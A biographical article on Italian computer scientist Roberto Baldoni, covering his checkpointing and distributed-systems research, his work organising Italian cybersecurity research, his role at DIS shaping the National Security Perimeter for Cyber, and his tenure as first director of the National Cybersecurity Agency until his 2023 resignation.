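# Roberto Baldoni: from distributed systems research to Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency

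## Distributed systems research and Italy's academic cybersecurity network, to 2017

Roberto Baldoni is an Italian computer scientist who became the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). He was a full professor at Sapienza University of Rome from 2002 to 2021. In December 2017 he took leave to become deputy director general of DIS, the department that coordinates Italy's intelligence agencies. He stayed there until August 2021 and ran the ACN from September 2021 to March 2023. *Roberto Baldoni*, a profile by the Washington think tank CEPA, lists his current post as senior adviser on technology and cybersecurity policy to Italy's ambassador to the United States.

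*Roberto Baldoni's home page* lists research stays at Cornell and at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, and visiting professorships at EPFL in Lausanne, at Rennes and at Southampton, all without dates. It doesn't mention his degrees or doctorate, and neither does the biography published by Sapienza University of Rome, which repeats much of the home page word for word. DBLP's *Roberto Baldoni*, his record in the main bibliography of computer science, starts in 1994, and its earliest entries mostly concern programs that compete for a limited resource. By about 2012, when he led Sapienza's distributed systems group and its Middleware Laboratory, he had around 200 peer-reviewed publications, according to CIS Sapienza's *Roberto Baldoni*.

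### Saving state so that a crash can be undone

A distributed system is a set of computers that share no memory or clock and cooperate only by exchanging messages. If one crashes, the others carry on, possibly with outdated information, whereas a crash on a single computer stops the whole computation. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, it is also impossible to tell whether a machine has crashed or is just slow. Dependability, the degree to which people can justifiably rely on a system to keep delivering its service, is therefore hard to achieve even when every machine is well built.

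The usual way to protect a process (a running program) against a crash is to copy its state to disk now and then. After a crash, the process restarts from the last copy, called a checkpoint. When there are several processes, their checkpoints must also be consistent with each other, and they often aren't if each process decides independently when to save.

For example, two bank servers, A and B, might each start with 500 euros and a checkpoint of that balance. B sends 50 euros to A, leaving B with 450 and A with 550, and A saves its state. A then sends 100 euros to B, leaving A with 450 and B with 550, and B saves its state. If A now crashes, it restarts from its last checkpoint with the 550 euros it held before sending the 100. B's balance still includes the 100 euros, but A has no record of sending them, so the two servers together hold 1,100 euros when only 1,000 ever existed.

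In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues define a set of states as consistent if, whenever one process's state shows that it received a message, the sender's state shows that it sent it. (A message can be sent but not yet received, because it may still be in transit.) So B has to go back as well. But B's only earlier checkpoint is the opening balance, from before it sent the 50 euros that A's checkpoint already includes. A must then return to its own opening balance, and all the work is lost in a chain of rollbacks known as the domino effect.

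| Restart point | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's checkpoint and B's later checkpoint | 550 | 550 | 1,100 |
| A's checkpoint and B's opening balance | 550 | 500 | 1,050 |
| A's checkpoint and a copy B makes just before accepting the 100 euros | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The last row avoids the problem, but B needs a rule for when to save. *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, by Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues, describes one of the oldest such rules, from 1984. Every process keeps a counter, adds one when it saves on its own initiative, and attaches the counter to each message it sends. A process that receives a number higher than its own adopts that number and saves *before* it handles the message. In the example, A's counter is at 1 when it sends the 100 euros and B's is at 0, so B saves first. Checkpoints with the same number are always consistent with each other. The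 servers send no extra messages and never have to pause at the same time. Researchers call the method communication-induced checkpointing and the additional saves forced checkpoints.

Forced checkpoints take time and disk space, so the research problem was to take as few as possible while still preventing every dangerous pattern. In *A Rollback in the History of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, Garcia, Vieira and Buzato (2017) explain that a checkpoint is useless, meaning that it can never belong to any consistent set, exactly when a "zigzag path" leads from it back to itself. A zigzag path is a chain of messages in which each message is sent by the process that receives the previous one, either in the same interval between checkpoints or in a later one. Within the same interval, a message may be sent before the previous one arrives. Without the forced save, such a path makes A's checkpoint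 useless. A sent the 100 euros after the checkpoint, and they reached B in the same interval in which B had sent the 50, which reached A before the checkpoint. The 100 euros arrived too late to cause B to send the 50, so a system that tracks only causes and effects does not detect the loop.

Baldoni, Helary and colleagues (1997) addressed these hidden dependencies in *A communication-induced checkpointing protocol that ensures rollback-dependency trackability*. Their protocol forces enough additional checkpoints that the processes can track every dependency between checkpoints in a list of numbers they update as they run. In simulation, it took fewer additional checkpoints than other protocols that give the same guarantee. For each checkpoint, it also supplies the earliest system-wide set that includes it.

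Baldoni, Quaglia and Raynal (1997) extended the theory to databases in *Consistent Data Checkpoints in Distributed Database Systems*. They could not apply it unchanged, because one transaction can touch several data items at once and so links more states than one message does. They proved that a given set of checkpoints can be part of a consistent checkpoint of the whole database if and only if no dependence path leads from any of them to another or back to itself.

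All this assumes that failures are mild. In the model that Garcia and colleagues describe, messages may be late but do arrive, and a process that fails halts and loses its working memory but never sends false data.

The protocols were less successful in practice than in theory. In a 1999 technical report, Alvisi and colleagues ran three protocols of this family, including one by Baldoni, Quaglia and Bruno Ciciani, on four compute-heavy benchmark programs. Processes took at least twice as many forced checkpoints as voluntary ones, so they lost most of the freedom to choose a convenient moment, which was supposed to be the method's advantage. The protocols also scaled poorly with the number of processes. Those based on counters seemed to work better than the kind Baldoni's group had built, which checks for suspicious message patterns and, with *n* processes, attaches *n*² values to each message.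 Alvisi and colleagues confined their findings to the programs they had tested, but later practice is consistent with them. According to *StreamGuard* (2026), high-performance computing relies mainly on coordinated checkpoints, where one failure sends every process back to a common recovery point. Baldoni's lasting contribution here is probably the account of which checkpoints fit together, more than the protocols.

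### Networks whose members or links keep changing

Unlike the two bank servers, machines in peer-to-peer networks join and leave all the time, which the field calls churn. In *Implementing a Register in a Dynamic Distributed System*, Baldoni, Bonomi and colleagues (2008) asked whether such a network can maintain even the simplest shared object, a register, which holds one value that any member can read or overwrite. Only the members store the value, so the latest version is lost if every machine that has it leaves before newcomers copy it.

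Their answer was yes, provided that churn runs at a constant rate and the register is "regular", a weaker kind in which a read that overlaps a write may return either the old value or the new one. In the conference version, Baldoni, Bonomi and colleagues (2009) presented two protocols, one for systems with a known limit on message delay and one for systems they called asynchronous. *Simulating a Shared Register in a System that Never Stops Changing* (2017) describes the setting more narrowly as "eventually synchronous", which means that delays eventually stay below some limit. Baldoni and his co-authors also showed that some such condition is unavoidable, because no protocol can guarantee that every read and write finishes when delays are unlimited and churn is unrestricted.

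Attiya and Chung (2015) then relaxed the conditions in *Simulating a Shared Register in an Asynchronous System that Never Stops Changing*, building the stronger "atomic" register for an asynchronous system that can also grow and shrink. They still had to limit churn, so that the machines entering and leaving in a fixed period were at most a constant fraction of those present.

In *Investigating the Cost of Anonymity on Dynamic Networks*, Di Luna and Baldoni (2015) studied the reverse case, in which the membership is fixed and the links change. All the nodes are identical and nameless except for one leader, which must count them. The nodes act in synchronous rounds and may send messages of any size. Before each round, an adversary rearranges the links to make counting as hard as possible, but it must keep the network connected.

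Suppose the leader listens on two channels and hears two messages on each. Write x₁ for the number of nodes that use only the first channel, x₂ for those that use only the second, and x₁₂ for those that use both. Then

x₁ + x₁₂ = 2 and x₂ + x₁₂ = 2.

Because the nodes have no names, the leader can't tell whether there are two nodes that each use both channels or four that each use one. It has to wait for another round, and the adversary can arrange that round so that some doubt remains. Di Luna and Baldoni proved that the adversary can prolong this doubt for a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, even when any message could reach every node within a fixed number of rounds.

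That result is a lower bound on the time counting takes. The exact counting algorithms that Di Luna and Baldoni cited were far slower than this bound, needing a number of rounds exponential in the size of the network. Di Luna and Viglietta (2022), in *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks Is Linear*, closed most of the gap with a method that finishes in 3*n* − 2 rounds for *n* nodes, where the best earlier method needed slightly more than *n*⁴. They also proved that any method needs at least roughly 2*n* rounds in the general case.

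### From crashes to attackers

Baldoni's earlier research dealt with accidental failures or theoretical attackers used in proofs. DBLP lists papers by him on real attacks from around 2009, beginning with early warning for financial infrastructure. Papers on port scans (probes for open entry points into a network) followed in 2011, and on malware by 2016. He was technical co-chair of CoMiFin, a European project on protecting financial infrastructure, and co-edited a book on the same subject in 2012.

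*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) is the best introduction to the later work. Symbolic execution is a way to find the rare input that makes a program misbehave, such as the one password that opens a backdoor. An analysis tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual inputs. At every branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for each. It then passes the conditions to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy them.

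The survey's opening example is a short function with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that fails if two internal variables, *x* and *y*, end up equal. When *a* is not zero and *b* is zero, the function sets *y* to 4 and *x* to 2(*a* + *b*). The function therefore fails on this path when 2(*a* + *b*) = 4, and the solver returns *a* = 2, *b* = 0. Each input can take 2³² values, so random testing would be very unlikely to hit that pair.

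If the tool explores every path and the solver can handle every condition, the tool finds all the dangerous inputs and raises no false alarms. Real programs rarely allow this, because loops can multiply the paths exponentially, calls to outside code have effects that the tool cannot track, and non-linear arithmetic produces conditions that solvers cannot handle. A common compromise is to run the program on actual inputs alongside the symbolic ones, which is faster but misses some paths. It can still find many bugs. Baldoni and colleagues cite Microsoft's development of Windows 7, during which symbolic execution accounted for nearly 30% of the bugs revealed by file fuzzing (feeding programs malformed files). *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a more recent survey, still treats the control of complexity as what decides whether the technique is usable.

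### Organising Italian cybersecurity research

Baldoni founded the Research Center for Cyber Intelligence and Information Security (CIS Sapienza) in March 2012. The *short cv* of Silvia Bonomi, a member of the centre and his co-author on the register papers, describes its aim as turning information from digital and physical surroundings into intelligence that helps prevent harmful incidents. A speaker biography from about 2017 by The Innovation Group, an Italian firm, names two of the larger projects he coordinated. TENACE brought together ten universities and research centres to work on protecting critical infrastructure. FILIERASICURA, funded by Cisco and the Italian defence company Leonardo, dealt with the security of that infrastructure's supply chain.

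In June 2014 he also became director of the Cybersecurity National Lab at CINI, the consortium of Italian universities for computer science. By his count, the lab brought together 260 academics from 40 universities, plus five research centres. CIS Sapienza describes itself as part of the lab. In February 2017, CINI and the National Research Council (CNR) set up a joint committee for cybersecurity research, with Baldoni as coordinator.

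ITASEC, the Italian Conference on Cybersecurity, gave the new network a place to meet. DBLP lists the first proceedings, from Venice in January 2017, which Baldoni edited with Alessandro Armando and Riccardo Focardi, and the second, from Milan in February 2018. His Sapienza biography calls him the founder of the conference, while The Innovation Group calls him one of the founders, which is the safer description.

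Other products were for people outside the universities. Baldoni led the public-private working groups that wrote the National Cybersecurity Framework, which Sapienza dates to 2015. It adapts a framework issued the year before by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts an organisation's security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Italian version kept that core and added levels of priority and maturity, so that a company could see what to do first and how far it had progressed. From January 2015, Baldoni also co-chaired a US–Italian working group on cybersecurity with NIST's Adam Sedgewick.

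Even so, the Framework was demanding for a firm with ten employees. The National Cybersecurity Essentials reduced it to fifteen basic controls for small businesses. The White Book on Cybersecurity, which Baldoni co-edited, was written for policymakers and set out the problems that the research community expected the country to face.

Baldoni founded CyberChallenge.it for students in 2017 with Camil Demetrescu, a co-author of the symbolic execution survey. It trains them through "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to recover a hidden piece of text. He calls it the largest initiative of its kind in the EU. Writing at the time of its fifth edition, some years after he had left academic life, he put participation at more than 40 universities and more than 5,000 people aged 16 to 23. He stopped directing CIS Sapienza and the CINI lab in December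 2017, the month he moved to DIS.

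## Deputy director at the intelligence coordination department, 2017 to 2021

DIS is part of the prime minister's office. It coordinates Italy's two intelligence agencies, AISE abroad and AISI at home, and the intelligence they gather to help protect the country's networks. Before 2017, responsibility for cybersecurity was spread across the government. The interior ministry protected critical infrastructure against computer crime, the defence ministry secured military networks, the economic development ministry oversaw the security of telecoms, and a digital agency, AgID, covered public administration.

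A decree of 17 February 2017 gave DIS the job of coordinating them (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2017). According to the decree's preamble, the government wanted a more direct link between the people preparing for a cyber crisis and the CISR, the committee of ministers for national security. DIS was a natural choice because its director general already chaired the committee's technical support body. Chittaro and Setola (2017) saw the result as a simpler organisation, in which one body, the Nucleo per la sicurezza cibernetica (cybersecurity unit), took over crisis management from a separate interministerial group.

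The decree reserved the chair of the Nucleo for a deputy director of DIS. On 22 December 2017, under Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni, the CISR chose Baldoni for the post. CINI's *Roberto Baldoni nominato vicedirettore generale del Dipartimento delle Informazioni per la Sicurezza* (2017) announced the appointment the next day. He reported to the director general, Alessandro Pansa, and was responsible only for cybersecurity. According to a 2020 speaker biography from the 5G Italy conference, he was also Italy's contact point with NATO on cyber policy.

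### The Nucleo and the national response team

The Nucleo had thirteen regular members: Baldoni, the prime minister's military adviser, and one representative each from DIS, the two intelligence agencies, six ministries, the civil protection department and AgID. It met at least once a month and kept an alert unit running day and night.

The 2017 decree defines a cyber crisis as an event that affects national security, or one that the responsible administrations can't handle separately by ordinary means. The Nucleo received reports of incidents, sent out warnings and decided whether an event met that definition. If it did, the Nucleo informed the prime minister through the director general of DIS and called in others as needed, such as the health and transport ministries, the fire service or the companies affected. The officials it called in needed the authority to commit their administrations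 on the spot. The prime minister could also convene the CISR, and the Nucleo then coordinated the ministries as they carried out the decisions. The Nucleo had no engineers of its own to repair systems, so it relied on existing technical teams.

Private operators of critical infrastructure had to report significant breaches to the Nucleo, which was part of an intelligence department. They also had to give the intelligence services access to their security operations centres when the intelligence law allowed it.

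The EU's 2016 NIS directive required member states to impose security and reporting duties on operators of essential services, such as energy and transport. Italy transposed it with Legislative Decree 65/2018 on 18 May 2018, nine days after the deadline. DIS became the single contact point for cross-border incidents, and Baldoni headed that office too.

The directive also required a national CSIRT, a team that receives incident reports, issues alerts and helps victims respond. Italy had two such teams, one at the economic development ministry for the country at large and one at AgID for public administration. In August 2019 the government transferred their role to a single CSIRT at DIS. BitMat's *Nasce il CSIRT Computer Security Incident Response Team* attributes the move to synergy with the contact point and the Nucleo, which were already there. Baldoni says the new CSIRT began operating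 in March 2020.

### The National Security Perimeter for Cyber

The Nucleo could coordinate a response but could not make a company secure its systems beforehand. Decree-Law 105/2019 created the National Security Perimeter for Cyber to do that. A decree-law takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within 60 days. Parliament converted this one in November 2019. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di perimetro di sicurezza nazionale cibernetica* (2019) is the text as first approved.

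The perimeter covers public and private bodies that have an office in Italy and either perform an essential function of the state or provide a service essential to civil, social or economic activities fundamental to the state's interests. That function or service must also depend on networks or computer systems. The government then weighs how much national security could be harmed if those systems malfunctioned, were even partly interrupted, or were misused. The test therefore covers accidents as well as attacks, as does the idea of dependability in Baldoni's research.

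The duties apply only to the networks, systems and services on which a body's essential function depends. Each body must submit a list of these assets, including their architecture and components, within six months and update it at least once a year. It must then follow security measures for them, including risk management, data protection, staff training, continuity of service and the choice of suppliers. It must also report incidents to the CSIRT, within one hour of discovery for the more serious types and six hours for the rest.

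| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Failing to prepare or update the asset list | €200,000 to €1.2 million |
| Reporting an incident late, or ignoring the security measures | €250,000 to €1.5 million |
| Buying equipment without the required notice, or using it without passing required tests | €300,000 to €1.8 million |

Anyone who gives false information to obstruct the asset lists, the screening of equipment or an inspection faces one to three years in prison.

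The law left most of the detail to five decrees. The first covers the selection of entities and the criteria for asset lists, and the second covers incident reports and security measures. The other three deal with equipment screening, covering the procedure, the categories of product and the accreditation of laboratories. Oliva and Fusco's *Quadri sinottici della cybersicurezza* dates the first decree to 30 July 2020 and the second to 14 April 2021. The law had allowed four months from November 2019 for the first and ten for the second, so they were about four and nearly seven months late. Those figures don't deduct the 45-day suspension allowed when the government consults the Council of State. The first deadline fell during Italy's initial Covid lockdown.

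Baldoni says on his home page that he conceived the perimeter and led the group that drafted it. The official bill, the Camera dei deputati's *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 21 settembre 2019, n. 105* (2019), bears the names of Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte and eight ministers. Government bills carry ministers' names whoever drafts them, so this neither supports nor contradicts his claim. A July 2019 draft, *DDL sicurezza cibernetica* (2019), already has the central definition almost word for word, so the idea predates the change of government that summer.

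Baldoni's role in putting the law into practice is better documented than his claim to have conceived the perimeter, which rests on his word. Under the law, the prime minister coordinated implementation with help from DIS. In February 2020 Baldoni explained the plan at ITASEC, the conference he had helped to found, and Creatori di Futuro's *Parte il cantiere per costruire il perimetro nazionale di cybersecurity* reported that 200 people were working on it. The 5G Italy biography, from later that year, describes him as leading the group drafting the five decrees. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, but this one was written while the work was under way.

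### Screening equipment before purchase

Under the regime, the national evaluation and certification centre (CVCN) examines certain equipment before a perimeter entity may use it. The law placed the centre in the economic development ministry, authorised up to 77 new staff and set aside €3.2 million for 2019 and €2.85 million a year from 2020 to 2023.

Before awarding a contract, the buyer notifies the CVCN and includes a risk assessment. The centre then has 45 days, which it can extend once by 15, to make preliminary checks and decide whether to impose conditions or tests. Tests must finish within 60 days. If the centre misses either deadline, the buyer may go ahead. The supplier must cooperate and pay for its part in the testing.

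None of this applied immediately. The Italian government's consolidated text of March 2022 shows that the duty to notify would begin once the CVCN was ready, and no later than 30 June 2022, almost three years after the decree-law. By then Baldoni had left DIS and was running the ACN, which had taken over the CVCN.

For example, a telecoms operator inside the perimeter may want new routers for the core of its network. Because the routers will serve a system on its asset list and belong to a category that the CVCN screens, the operator notifies the centre. The centre asks for tests after 39 days, the average in 2025 according to the ACN's *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026). The operator can then sign the contract, as long as a clause makes it conditional on the test results.

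The supplier must then build a test environment that resembles the operator's network but is separate from it, so that an untested router can't disrupt the live service. This stage has no legal time limit and took 123 days on average in 2025. The tests took another 51 days. At that pace, the operator gets its answer after 213 days, or about seven months. Approval may come with conditions on how to use the routers.

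A year later, at three in the morning, staff discover that an intruder has shut down several of the routers. The operator must report the incident to the CSIRT by four if it is of a type on the one-hour list, and by nine otherwise. Under the 2019 law, the CSIRT forwarded the report to DIS for the Nucleo, and DIS passed it to the interior ministry's telecoms security office and to the economic development ministry. If the operator can restore service alone, the Nucleo may only need to warn other companies. If the failure has cut off emergency calls in several regions, the Nucleo brings in the ministries concerned and informs the prime minister. If the operator had installed the routers without notifying the CVCN, it would risk a fine of up to €1.8 million, and the law adds a three-year ban on holding management posts in companies.

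### 5G and the European crisis network

For 5G equipment from suppliers outside the EU, the operator would also have faced the government's "golden power", its right to veto deals in strategic sectors or attach conditions to them. Maccarrone (2020) explains that the perimeter decree also revised these powers and restored many provisions of an earlier decree, which had lapsed partly because of the government crisis of August 2019. Under the 2019 rules, a company had to notify the prime minister's office within ten days of signing a 5G contract. The government then had 30 days to respond, or up to 70 in technically complex cases. Operators now submit annual purchasing plans instead, and the ACN analysed 18 plans and seven updates in 2025.

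In January 2020 the EU's member states agreed on a "toolbox" of measures to reduce the risks from 5G suppliers. Baldoni says Italy was one of the countries that led its creation. The ACN says the toolbox inspired the Italian decrees approving operators' plans, especially the requirements to use more than one supplier for radio equipment.

Baldoni also credits Italy and France with proposing CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises. It sits between the EU's technical network of CSIRTs and its arrangements for political decisions in a crisis, much as the Nucleo sat between Italy's technical teams and the CISR. In 2025 the ACN led the working group for BlueOLEx, the network's annual exercise.

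### The perimeter in 2026

The regime is still in force, and the ACN has taken over nearly all the functions that the 2019 law gave to DIS and the economic development ministry. At the end of 2025 the perimeter contained 121 entities in eleven sectors, including energy, telecoms, transport, finance and defence.

The names of these entities are secret. Under the November 2019 text, the first implementing decree would have named them, but a later amendment moved the names to a separate act that the government does not publish and that nobody can obtain through an access request. The argument for secrecy is that a public list would show attackers which organizations to target. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government has left out an important company or included one without good reason. Parliament has some oversight because its intelligence committee receives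 the list and every update within ten days of adoption.

Delay is the easiest problem to measure. The CVCN had 112 cases open at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. Legal deadlines protect buyers if the centre is slow, but most of the waiting occurs while suppliers prepare for tests, a stage with no deadline. The ACN says it has shortened this stage by about a third since 2024 by using clearer templates and holding an initial meeting for everyone involved. It also reuses earlier results when it can, which should reduce suppliers' costs as well. It approved 33 purchases this way in 2025, up from 16 in 2024. Public bodies have had less help with costs, because the 2019 law requires them to upgrade their systems from existing budgets.

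The centre closed 131 cases in 2025, refusing only one and approving 68 without tests. Its 29 tests found 38 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 28 of them of high or critical severity. Manufacturers had fixed six by the time of the report. The testing therefore seems useful, but the figures also show that flaws take much longer to repair than to find. The ACN did less to check the entities themselves, beginning only two inspections of perimeter members that year.

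The overlap with EU rules has grown since NIS2, the successor to the NIS directive, extended security duties to thousands of Italian organisations. The 2019 law already allowed a company subject to both regimes to file one incident report for both, and to keep its NIS security measures if they were at least as strict as those of the perimeter. Italy's NIS2 decree has an article on coordination with the perimeter, and *Determinazione ACN n. 379907* creates a category for entities that fall under both, with a separate definition for their perimeter systems. A large operator may therefore still have to track which of its systems fall under which rules.

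Law 90/2024 also expanded the purchasing rules. It requires public bodies, and private companies in the perimeter, to consider a set of essential security features when they buy technology for uses tied to strategic national interests. Where national security is involved, it also favours bids that include cybersecurity technology from Italy, other EU or NATO members, or certain partner countries.

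## First director of the National Cybersecurity Agency, 2021 to 2023

By 2021 the cybersecurity work at DIS was mostly regulation and emergency response, which are unusual tasks for an intelligence department. This was a large part of Mario Draghi's case for Decree-Law 82/2021, which his government issued on 14 June 2021 to create the ACN. The explanatory report in Camera dei deputati's *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82* (2021) traces the problem to 2012, when the intelligence sector began gradually acquiring tasks that served national security but were not typical of intelligence work.

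The old arrangement was also slow. Ministers discussed cybersecurity in the CISR, which also deals with the intelligence services and so works under strict secrecy, and the government expected a separate committee to move faster. Italy had more than 20 authorities for the NIS rules, including regional governments for health care and drinking water, and operators often asked for a single one. Funding was another factor, because the recovery plan that the cabinet approved in April 2021 included cybersecurity projects and the creation of a national agency.

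Baldoni says he chaired the group that drafted the law. Franco Gabrielli, the undersecretary responsible for intelligence, set up the group in April 2021, so the drafting took about two months. As with the perimeter, the evidence for Baldoni's role in the drafting is his own account.

### Outside intelligence, under the prime minister

The decree made the ACN responsible for prevention and resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Cyber intelligence stayed with the intelligence services, military cyber defence with the defence ministry, and criminal investigation with the police. The agency took over the CSIRT, the CVCN, and supervision of the perimeter and the NIS rules. It also became responsible for certification and for security rules on telecoms and public cloud services. It can inspect and fine organisations, and its director general chairs the Nucleo.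 The old NIS authorities kept a smaller role, proposing changes to the list of essential operators in their own sectors.

The ACN sits outside the intelligence sector, but the drafters adapted its legal design from the law that governs DIS and the two intelligence agencies. They chose that law over the one for ordinary government agencies partly because they wanted the prime minister to control the ACN directly. The prime minister alone sets overall policy, adopts the national strategy, and appoints and dismisses the director general. The director general's term lasts up to four years, with extensions of up to four more. A new committee, the CIC, advises on policy and monitors it. Its members are the prime minister, ten other ministers and the delegated authority, the member of the government who oversees the intelligence services, and the director general is its secretary.

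The prime minister may delegate the remaining powers, but only to the delegated authority for intelligence if there is one. Draghi delegated them to Gabrielli on 13 September 2021. Cybersecurity had left the intelligence system, but the same member of the government was still responsible for both.

Parliament's oversight consists mainly of a right to be informed. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, learns of top appointments in advance, but the decree doesn't give it a veto. It can summon the director general, gives opinions on the agency's internal regulations, and receives a yearly report on the ACN's national security work. Parliament as a whole receives a separate yearly report. By the end of September 2022, Baldoni had appeared before COPASIR three times.

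In November 2026, a critic quoted in Zazoom's *Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale Mancini* (2026) called the separation the wrong choice and warned that Italy's technological infrastructure was vulnerable. Such a split can slow the flow of intelligence to the people who help victims. The law addresses this through the Nucleo, where the intelligence side kept its seats.

### Opening the agency

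Parliament converted the decree-law on 4 August 2021, and Draghi appointed Baldoni by decree the next day. The agency began work on 1 September, which probably explains why some accounts date the appointment to that month. Senato della Repubblica's *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione del decreto-legge* (2022), a government report to Parliament that covers the first thirteen months, gives both dates. Nunzia Ciardi became deputy director general on 16 September.

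The ACN started with very few staff and only some of its powers. It took over the functions of DIS, including the CSIRT, in September 2021, those of the economic development ministry in June 2022, just in time for the CVCN to open by its legal deadline, and those of the digital administration in September 2022. The reform also needed about 40 implementing decrees. Many of them had to pass through the CIC, parliamentary committees and COPASIR, which the government told Parliament had produced broad agreement but slowed the process.

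The law tied salaries to those of the Bank of Italy to attract specialists. Short contracts still deterred candidates, especially those working abroad, so in March 2022 the government allowed four-year contracts, renewable for another four years. The ACN also absorbed staff from DIS and other bodies, borrowed staff from elsewhere in government and ran six public hiring competitions.

On 30 September 2022 the agency had 113 staff, against 300 posts planned for 2023, and had opened five of its seven departments. It expected to have about 140 permanent employees by the end of the year. Baldoni says it hired a first core of 170 during his tenure, which fits that trend. That would be little more than half of the 300 posts, and about a fifth of the 800 staff he says the law provided for by 2027. He says the planned budget for 2027 was €110 million.

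### Sorting public data

In September 2021, the month it opened, the ACN published its first major policy, a cloud strategy for public administration, with the ministry for digital innovation under Vittorio Colao. Such a new agency is unlikely to have done most of the work. The government later described the ACN's part as close collaboration with the ministry's digital department.

The strategy classifies public data and services by the harm that compromising them could cause. Data are "strategic" if a compromise could harm national security, "critical" if it could disrupt functions that matter to society, health, safety or the economy, and "ordinary" if it could do neither. Patients' medical records, for example, are critical, while the contents of a town's website are ordinary. Cloud services that host data in a higher class must meet stricter requirements.

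The ACN's own contribution is clearer in the later work of classifying data and qualifying cloud suppliers. Baldoni signed the rules for both. By autumn 2022 the agency had processed the classifications of about 16,000 local administrations through an online platform. For central government, it worked with Sogei, the finance ministry's IT company, on an algorithm to classify services.

### The 2022 strategy and the EU money

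On 17 May 2022, Draghi adopted the National Cybersecurity Strategy for 2022 to 2026, which the ACN had prepared with the other administrations concerned. Its three aims are to protect important systems, respond to attacks and develop technology safely, and it treats training, public awareness and cooperation as necessary for all three. The accompanying plan divides the work into 82 measures and names the bodies responsible for each.

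The last measure required the ACN to define, within a year, indicators of progress on each of the others. The agency held a first meeting with all the administrations in July 2022, and Baldoni says a document with the indicators and guidelines went to Parliament by the end of the year. The strategy had no dedicated national fund at first. In its November 2022 report, the government recommended creating two, one to carry out the measures and one to run the resulting projects. Both now exist, and the government used them to allocate about €472 million in three rounds between 2023 and 2025.

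Italy's EU-funded recovery plan had already made a much larger sum, €623 million, available for cybersecurity. Baldoni says he planned the projects at DIS between February and July 2021 and then coordinated them at the ACN. The Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (2026) gives the same total in its report for 2025 and confirms that it manages the investment. It runs some projects itself and passes money for others to outside bodies, mostly public administrations.

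Spending took time to build up. While director, Baldoni told the magazine Formiche, in an interview relayed by Business24, that 77 projects were active for central administrations and constitutional bodies, worth €28 million in all. That was less than 5% of the programme's total, although other parts of the programme paid for national services and testing laboratories. He says the agency met every EU milestone due by the end of 2022. Milestones in these programmes can be legal or organisational steps, so meeting them does not mean the systems were finished.

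Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), where staff watch their systems for signs of attack. Baldoni launched HyperSOC to do this at national level. An intruder who tries the same trick on ten companies may look like background noise to each of them, but someone watching all ten can see the pattern much more easily. Baldoni compares the project to Israel's Cyberdome. In his account of his time at the agency, it is still in its first prototype phase.

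### The attacks of 2022 and the February 2023 alert

Russia invaded Ukraine less than six months after the ACN opened. The Nucleo met with more than 50 private operators in energy, telecoms and finance to warn them and to find out whether attackers had already reached them. Between September 2021 and September 2022 it met nine times in full and 21 times in a smaller group. In April 2022 Baldoni issued a circular on the types of security product for which public bodies should find other suppliers. The law behind it dealt with companies linked to Russia, because their customers might stop receiving updates.

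In May 2022 the pro-Russian group Killnet flooded the websites of the Senate, the defence ministry and other institutions with traffic, making some of them unreachable. The CSIRT published technical advice on limiting such attacks. Late that summer, hackers attacked the oil and gas company Eni and GSE, the state-owned energy services company. Il Foglio attributed those attacks to a group close to the Kremlin. The newspaper judged that Italy was under attack from hackers but making progress.

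The agency also asked for changes in the law that year. Perimeter companies had to report only incidents that affected the systems on their asset lists, so the ACN could miss an intruder who had so far reached only an unlisted office network. An amendment the agency helped write in summer 2022 required the companies to report incidents on unlisted systems too, within 72 hours. The government also told Parliament that ACN staff needed more legal protection when they worked on a victim's computers after an attack.

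The ACN issued the best-known alert of Baldoni's tenure on Sunday 5 February 2023. It warned that criminals were attacking servers running VMware's ESXi software in many countries with ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. ESXi lets one physical machine do the work of many, so a single successful attack can disable several services. The attackers were using a flaw that VMware had fixed in February 2021. France's response team had issued its own warning two days before the ACN did.

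An unrelated failure on the network of TIM, Italy's largest telecoms company, cut off many users the same day and added to the alarm. On Monday Alfredo Mantovano, who had succeeded Gabrielli when Giorgia Meloni's government took office, met Baldoni and the head of DIS. The government then said that no institution or leading company in a sector critical to national security had been hit, and that the attack looked like the work of criminals rather than a hostile state. The warning was sound, but it mainly reached people who had ignored a patch for two years. For most organisations outside the perimeter, the ACN could do little more than tell them to install it.

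The more serious criticism concerned staffing. Terzogiornale, a small opinion outlet, argued that unfilled posts at the ACN were one reason Italy seemed exposed to hackers. It didn't blame Baldoni, whom it described as one of the leading experts in the field and said was still putting in place what the law required.

### The resignation

On 6 March 2023, news agencies reported that Baldoni was leaving. He had served 19 months of a term that could have lasted four years. According to Avionews' *Frattasi head of Italian cybersecurity*, he resigned and handed the post back to the government.

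By Wednesday Il Foglio was naming two favourites to succeed him, Bruno Frattasi and Carlo Masidi. Mantovano briefed COPASIR for an hour that evening. On the way in, he told journalists that the cabinet would make the appointment the next day, but he did not say who it would be. Inside, he reportedly confirmed that it would be Frattasi.

The cabinet met on Thursday 9 March (Consiglio dei ministri, 2023) in Cutro, the Calabrian town near which a boat carrying migrants had sunk in February. Its main business was a decree on immigration, but it also appointed Frattasi (Perrone, *Cybersecurity changes*), filling one of the country's most sensitive technical posts in three days.

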